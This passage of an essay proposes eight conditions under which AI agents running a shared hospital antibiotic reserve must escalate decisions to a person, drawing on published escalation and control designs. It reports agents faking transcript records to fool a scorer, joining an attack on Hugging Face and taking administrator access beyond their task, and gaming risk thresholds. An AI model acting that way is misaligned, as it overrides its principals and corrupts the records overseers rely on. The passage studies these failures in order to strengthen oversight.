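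All these remedies come too late for a patient who has died of an untreated infection. A defender of liability can reply that the prospect of paying damages changes what people do beforehand. A reserve that expects to pay for its agents' mistakes has reason to put a lock on destruction orders, and its insurer might insist on one. But this works only if people foresee the danger, and if the owners have enough money to lose and expect the clinics to win in court.

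Mohsen and Naumov make the problem of timing precise with an "irrecoverability index" for each point in a decision process. The index is the largest number of agents that any division of control could make responsible for harm from that point on. It is zero once harm is certain, for example after factory 1 has chosen lake A and factory 2 has chosen C. For the antibiotics, it reaches zero when the warehouse starts destroying the last of the stock, and an appeal board that meets the next morning cannot raise it.

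## Which conditions should send a decision to a human?

Nobody can restore the antibiotics once the warehouse destroys them, so the agents have to call a person first. They can't call about everything, because reviewers who receive too many requests stop reading them carefully. Researchers have published several rules for choosing what to escalate, based on the agents' own view of the risk, whether the agents agree, or instructions that a person wrote in advance.

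### Escalation rules already published

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking medical decisions, modelled on a hospital hierarchy. AI agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in up to three tiers. Each agent rates the risk of a case from low to critical, gives its confidence and reasons, and recommends for or against escalation. A single recommendation to escalate refers the case to the next tier, but the agents there can refuse it and send it back with comments. An agent that spots a danger may therefore fail to get others to act on it.

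The agents requested human review more often when they were confident than when they were unsure. They had rated most of the cases with confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk. An agent can be sure that a case is dangerous, so a rule that escalated only doubtful cases would miss many of the worst ones. In a small study with six doctors and 20 cases, adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

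The rule has no separate input for whether a decision can be undone, how long a doctor will take to answer, or who else the decision affects. The last omission matters even in triage, where treating one patient first makes another wait.

Kota proposes a rule based on agreement, drawn from the study of models that settled real-world questions. When the three models voted separately, they were right 88% of the time if all three agreed and 58% of the time if they split 2 to 1. A split is therefore a good reason to call a person. But the models agreed so often that most of the majority's mistakes were unanimous, about 114 out of 203. In one case, all three wrongly concluded that the S&P 500 index had not risen above 6,699.99 during a period in 2025. They had only forecasts written before the period began, and they took the lack of later reports as a sign that the index had not reached that level.

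Kota would therefore let the models settle a question only if they agree and their average confidence is high. That would leave few errors but send just over half the questions to people. One existing system for settling such questions takes 48 to 96 hours to resolve a dispute, which may be tolerable for a bet but not for a decision about a hospital's medicine. The rule also ignores how serious a mistake would be, so it applies the same test to a question about the lyrics of a pop album as to one about an election. It would have escalated the antibiotic vote because two agents dissented, but it would have let the agents go ahead if all nine had confidently voted for destruction.

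*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) places the escalation rule outside the agents. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture, the person legally responsible for an agent sets out in advance what it may do, partly in ordinary legal language and partly in code. Separate software checks each act before it happens and returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate, or forward to the system that keeps the relevant legal records. The software escalates cases that the instructions cannot settle or that they reserve for a person. The agent cannot suppress the escalation request. If the person approves, the software carries out only the exact act in the request.

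Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions cannot restrain conduct they don't cover. A price ceiling and a list of approved customers, for example, would not stop an agent from misleading those customers. The contracts also may not cover harm to outsiders, whose only remedy, if any, would then be through the courts. The twelve clinics would be outsiders unless the hospitals chose to include them. The architecture is still mostly a design, and no results from its simulations have been published.

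### Eight conditions

The eight conditions in the table are a proposal based on these rules, theories of legitimacy and the recorded behaviour of agents. Nobody has tested them as a set. Any one of them is enough to require a call to a person. They apply only to consequential decisions, so an agent can reorder bandages without checking them, but any change to the agents' own powers counts as consequential. The thresholds are examples, and the hospitals and clinics would have to set the real ones together.

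| | Escalate if | Test at the antibiotic reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action cannot be undone within the expected review time | People can undo it for less time than 19 out of 20 recent reviews took |
| 2 | It exceeds what the principals authorised | No current written permission from every owner covers this action, batch, quantity and purpose |
| 3 | Parties with large stakes are unrepresented or unreachable | Parties with more than 10% of the stakes have not acknowledged the proposal |
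| 4 | The effective number of votes is too low | The votes are worth fewer than three independent ones, and the panel has no audited record on similar questions |
| 5 | A set minority objects | Two agents object, for any stated reason |
| 6 | It changes the agents' own powers, rules, records or channel to humans | A trial run on a copy of the system changes any setting on a protected list |
| 7 | The agents themselves declared or renewed the emergency | No person or laboratory has confirmed the emergency, or the agents want to extend it |
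| 8 | Small steps add up to any of these | The past week's actions by all agents, taken together, meet one of the other tests |

**Reversibility.** A human reviewer can reverse an action only if the review finishes while the action can still be undone. The test uses the time a slow review takes, because an average hides long delays. Suppose a review at the reserve usually takes 25 minutes, and 19 out of 20 finish within an hour. A quarantine that is harmless for four hours passes the test. A shipment that the warehouse can recall for only 40 minutes fails, even though a typical review would finish in time.

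**Authority.** An agent should need a permission that covers its action, not just the absence of a prohibition. The permission should also state a purpose, because the same warehouse command might dispose of expired drugs or destroy good ones. Sometimes the law reserves a decision for a particular person. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2018 Australian case about a letter that a computer had produced. Most of the judges ruled that the letter did not amount to a decision, since an authorised officer must first come to a conclusion.

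**Absent parties.** If stakes are measured by patients with no substitute, as in the earlier example, the nine hospitals that voted held 18 of the 180 units, so parties with 90% of the stakes had no part in the decision. The pharmacist has no mandate from the clinics either, but can telephone them and refuse to proceed until they answer. People have to list the affected parties beforehand, or the agents could avoid escalation by leaving the clinics out. The stakes should also reflect the particular decision, since destroying the stock threatens the clinics' supply but a half-hour quarantine does them no harm.

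**Effective votes.** The errors of Kota's three models had an average correlation of 0.60, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The test still allows an exception for a panel with a good audited record, since even correlated models can be reliable on a familiar kind of question. A panel that has correctly read thousands of delivery notes qualifies for the exception on delivery notes but not on contamination warnings, which are rare and often ambiguous.

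**Objections.** A minority may have noticed something that the majority missed, and asking a person to review the decision does less harm than ignoring the problem. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found 11 systems that let a designated party cancel a decision after a vote. This power protects members against attackers who hold votes only briefly, as the Beanstalk attacker did, but it also lets one party block any decision. Under the proposed condition, objectors can only bring in a person, who may still approve the plan.

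*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets a stricter rule. An objection counts only if it identifies a concrete technical fault that others can check. It then blocks the proposal until the objector withdraws it or accepts a documented answer. This rule filters out many unhelpful objections, but it might also exclude an objection that a plan is unkind or that nobody asked the clinics. A pharmacist can consider those objections, so the reserve should accept them.

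Requiring more objections before a proposal goes to a person can greatly reduce the number of harmless proposals sent. If the chance of a mistaken objection is 2%, as in the silence-procedure example, requiring two objections instead of one cuts the share of harmless proposals that go to a person from about 70% to 34%, and requiring three cuts it to 12%. Agents that share a model may make these mistakes together, which would change these percentages, so the reserve would have to use its own records to decide how many objections to require.

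**The agents' own powers.** Agents that can change their own rules can remove every other condition for sending a decision to a human, so at the reserve a person should approve any such change. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol*, the software modules that voted on proposals also suggested changes to the voting procedure, including the schedule for how much support a proposal needs. That was the purpose of the experiment.

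Records need the same protection. METR found that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents whose transcripts it examined were interested in tampering with those transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent succeeded in making small fakes, where it had run a different command from the one on record. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to deceive people, but a person who relied on the same record would also have been misled.

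The preview of new laws in Rehm's simulated fishery suggests a way to test for such changes. The reserve could run agents' commands on a copy of its system and check whether they change anything on a protected list, including permissions, voting thresholds, logs and the pharmacists' telephone numbers. The test would have to run past any delay written into a command, or it would miss delayed effects, as Rehm's preview did.

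**Emergencies.** Agents that gain extra powers in an emergency should not be the only ones who decide whether there is one. In Rehm's fishery, an agent called Luke proposed a law named "emergency_population_cap". Laws there stayed in force until the agents repealed or amended them, so a measure meant for a short crisis could become permanent if no agent acted to end it. At the reserve, a person would have to approve each extension.

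If each agent could discard 2% of the stock as routine waste, fifty agents could empty the reserve overnight without any agent breaking its limit. The software therefore has to add up actions across agents as well as over time. Blycha and colleagues plan to combine records from many agents to find transactions that break the rules only when taken together. This requires a shared log, which is easy to set up at one warehouse but much harder across several companies.

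### What to do while waiting

A holding action is the least drastic reversible step that limits harm while the agents try to reach a person. The agents should take one only if the owners and the people it affects approved it in advance. They should report it at once to a named person and everyone it affects. It should lapse at a fixed time unless someone with authority ratifies it.

The report should contain the original warning, what the agents have already done, the exact action that needs approval, and what will happen if nobody answers. If the pharmacist approves destroying one batch, the software should destroy only that batch.

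The danger of letting a quarantine lapse is that drugs that may be contaminated become available again. Before the four hours are up, the agents should therefore call a second pharmacist and then a manager at each hospital. If nobody has decided by 6 a.m., the warehouse could release stock only to staff who have read the warning and still ask for it. The hospitals and clinics would then decide for their own patients, and the agents could not start a new quarantine based on the same warning.

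What the agents may do depends on whether the action is reversible and whether a person can decide before the delay causes harm:

| | A person can decide before waiting does harm | Waiting does harm before a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can be undone** | Ask first. Example: changing next week's deliveries | Take the holding action approved in advance, report it, and let it lapse without ratification. Example: quarantining a suspect batch |
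| **The action cannot be undone** | Wait for the person. Example: destroying a batch already in quarantine | Act only if people approved this exact response in advance. Otherwise do nothing irreversible and keep calling. Example: avoiding a collision between aircraft |

A good holding action gives people time to make the irreversible decision. Before the quarantine, destroying the stock looked urgent because contaminated drugs might have reached patients while the pharmacist was asleep. Once the stock is in quarantine, destroying it at 2 a.m. makes no one safer than destroying it at noon.

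### The verdict on the antibiotics

The nine agents should have quarantined the stock, if they had permission to, and called the pharmacist about destroying it.

| Condition | Destroying the stock | Quarantining it for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | **Met:** nobody can undo it | Not met: four hours is longer than a slow review |
| Authority | **Met:** the owners never approved it | Not met if the hospitals and clinics approved it in advance |
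| Absent parties | **Met:** parties with 90% of the stakes took no part | Not met: nobody loses anything in that time |
| Effective votes | **Met:** about 1.6 | **Met:** about 1.6 |
| Objections | **Met:** two agents objected | Not met: the two objectors preferred it |
| The agents' own powers | Not met | Not met |
| Emergency | **Met:** nobody had confirmed the warning | **Met:** nobody had confirmed the warning |
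| Small steps | Not met: it was a single large step | Not met, unless the week's earlier quarantines had already caused shortages |

Destruction meets six conditions, so the need to call a human does not depend on the exact thresholds. It would still meet four if the votes had come from nine unrelated models and all nine had agreed. Quarantine meets two, so it also requires a call, but the agents can impose it while they are calling.

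On a normal night, the quarantine would begin within a minute of the warning and the pharmacist would answer at 2:25. The pharmacist could release the stock, or keep it in quarantine and order a second laboratory test. Destroying it would still require approval from someone the hospitals and clinics had authorised to make that decision. That person might not be available until morning, but waiting would do no harm if the quarantine held and the clinics had enough other stock.

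Now suppose a patient at one hospital is due a dose from the reserve at 2:10. The pharmacist will probably not answer until 2:25, so the quarantine could now harm that patient. Neither a contaminated injection nor the effects of a dangerous delay can be undone.

The patient's doctor or nurse has a better claim to decide about this dose than the pharmacist, and is probably closer. The hospital's agent should alert the ward at once and leave the general quarantine in place. The staff may know that the dose can safely wait half an hour, or they may have another batch or a different antibiotic. If the patient needs this dose immediately, a doctor who knows about the warning should be able to override the quarantine for that patient.

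If nobody on the ward answers by 2:10, the agents should follow a default that doctors chose beforehand for that drug and condition. If one warning in a hundred is real, withholding the dose makes sense only when a contaminated dose would do more than a hundred times as much harm as a late one. Doctors can make that comparison in advance for each important drug. If they haven't, the agents have no good way to make it in ten minutes, and the conditions for escalating to a human can't replace the doctors' judgement.

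### The email, the 40-second window and the aircraft

The conditions should also give sensible answers in cases that weren't invented to illustrate them. One of the OpenAI agents wanted to email a researcher from an account it had gained access to, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. A single veto would not meet a threshold of two, but three other conditions required a call to a person: nobody can reliably recall an email, no principal had authorised the agent to use the account, and neither the account's owner nor the researcher had any say. Those conditions would have required the call even if every agent on the board had approved the email. The veto protected the researcher, but no person learned that an agent had access to the account.

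In the case of the 40-second veto window, another agent took silence as permission to go ahead. The proposal had only one vote, because no other agent had acknowledged it, and OpenAI had not authorised the agents' project. Both facts required escalation. Waiting longer would not have helped much, because an agent that allowed 25 minutes for objections would still have been consulting only other agents on an unauthorised message board.

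These two cases are fairly easy because the agents should not have been on the board. Aircraft collision avoidance is a harder test because it works well yet meets several of the conditions. Pilots cannot undo a collision, the passengers have no say, and the equipment itself determines when there is an emergency. But if the equipment had to wait for an air traffic controller's approval, the aircraft might collide first.

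The case belongs in the last cell of the four-case table, where an action is irreversible and there is no time to ask a human. People made the decision years earlier, when they approved the equipment and the rule that pilots should follow it. Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance" and compare it to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The investor is responsible for the resulting trades even while asleep. They also cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, its users had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

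Advance approval could easily become an excuse for skipping escalation, so it should be narrow. Collision-avoidance equipment is a good model because it responds only to a danger that instruments can measure. A standing permission to destroy any drug after a contamination warning would be too broad, because the warning may be false and because some patients would lose their medicine to protect others.

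### Gaming, overload and delay

Agents can aim just below any fixed threshold. An agent that wanted to avoid escalation to a human could describe an action as reversible, divide it into smaller ones or understate the stakes for the clinics. Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to rate cases as low-risk and resist escalation. As they added more of these agents, the system's safety scores fell but stayed above those of two rival systems. A rule that relies on the agents' own ratings therefore depends on the agents rating cases accurately.

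Most of the proposed tests can use other evidence. The warehouse can record how long reversals take, and people can list the affected parties and estimate their stakes. The reserve should also send people a random sample of decisions that fell just below a threshold. If fifty disposal orders each come to 1.9% of the stock when the limit is 2%, a person should hear about the pattern. These checks make the tests harder to game, but an agent may still find a harmful action that no test measures.

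Eight conditions produce more escalations than one, and too many would overload the reviewers. Besides grouping related requests, the reserve can approve routine actions in advance. In Blycha and colleagues' design, if a person keeps approving the same kind of action, the software can suggest a standing permission, which the person would need to approve only once. Before agreeing, the reserve should check a sample of the earlier approvals, since the person may have given them out of fatigue. The design also limits the escalation rate for a whole group of agents, so that they cannot send more requests by copying themselves. If there are still too many requests, the agents have to do less, even though the reserve loses some useful work.

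Waiting can also be the wrong decision. In one version of Ko and Jin's story, the objects around the boy disagreed for days and told nobody. Under the proposed conditions, the two that wanted to act would have been enough to bring in a person, perhaps the school counsellor, whom the objects considered in another version. Each escalation should also have a deadline, a second person to call, and a default that people chose in advance. These measures answer the objection for foreseeable situations. In a new kind of emergency, with no approved response and nobody available, agents that follow the rule will sometimes let people suffer harm that the agents could have prevented.

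### Objections that remain

The person who answers may have no better claim to decide than the agents. The clinics chose neither the hospitals' pharmacist nor the nine agents. Reaching a qualified person also doesn't guarantee a good answer. The six doctors in Kim and colleagues' study agreed moderately about whether the cases needed human oversight but poorly about whether the system's recommendations were appropriate, so a different doctor on duty might have decided differently.

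Part of the answer is to route each decision to someone with authority over it, such as the ward doctor for one patient's dose. A person can also gain authority in ways the nine agents could not. The hospitals and clinics can jointly appoint the pharmacist, question the pharmacist's reasons and choose someone else next year. If they haven't given the pharmacist authority in this way, calling the pharmacist makes the decision more accountable but doesn't settle whether it is legitimate.

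Escalating to a human can itself cause harm. In the version of the story where the boy was only playing a computer game, his parents confronted him, he felt betrayed, and he began leaving his phone in his locker. The escalation was irreversible because the objects could not make his parents forget what they had been told. Agents can reduce this harm by choosing the recipient carefully and sending only the information that person needs, but sometimes they cannot ask for help without exposing someone.

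The most serious objection is that agents may not follow the rule. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Adding eight conditions to their instructions might have changed little. Software that the agents cannot alter, such as a lock on the warehouse's destruction orders, has to enforce the conditions and call a human itself.

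Even this protects only the actions that pass through the lock. METR reports that, towards the end of the incident, the OpenAI agents gained administrator access to the internal system that supplied their software packages. Blycha and colleagues accept that someone who runs agents outside their framework can escape its controls, although other organisations can refuse to deal with those agents. The reserve can lock only its own warehouse, so an agent that persuaded the supplier to cancel every delivery could leave the clinics with no antibiotics without ever sending a destruction order.
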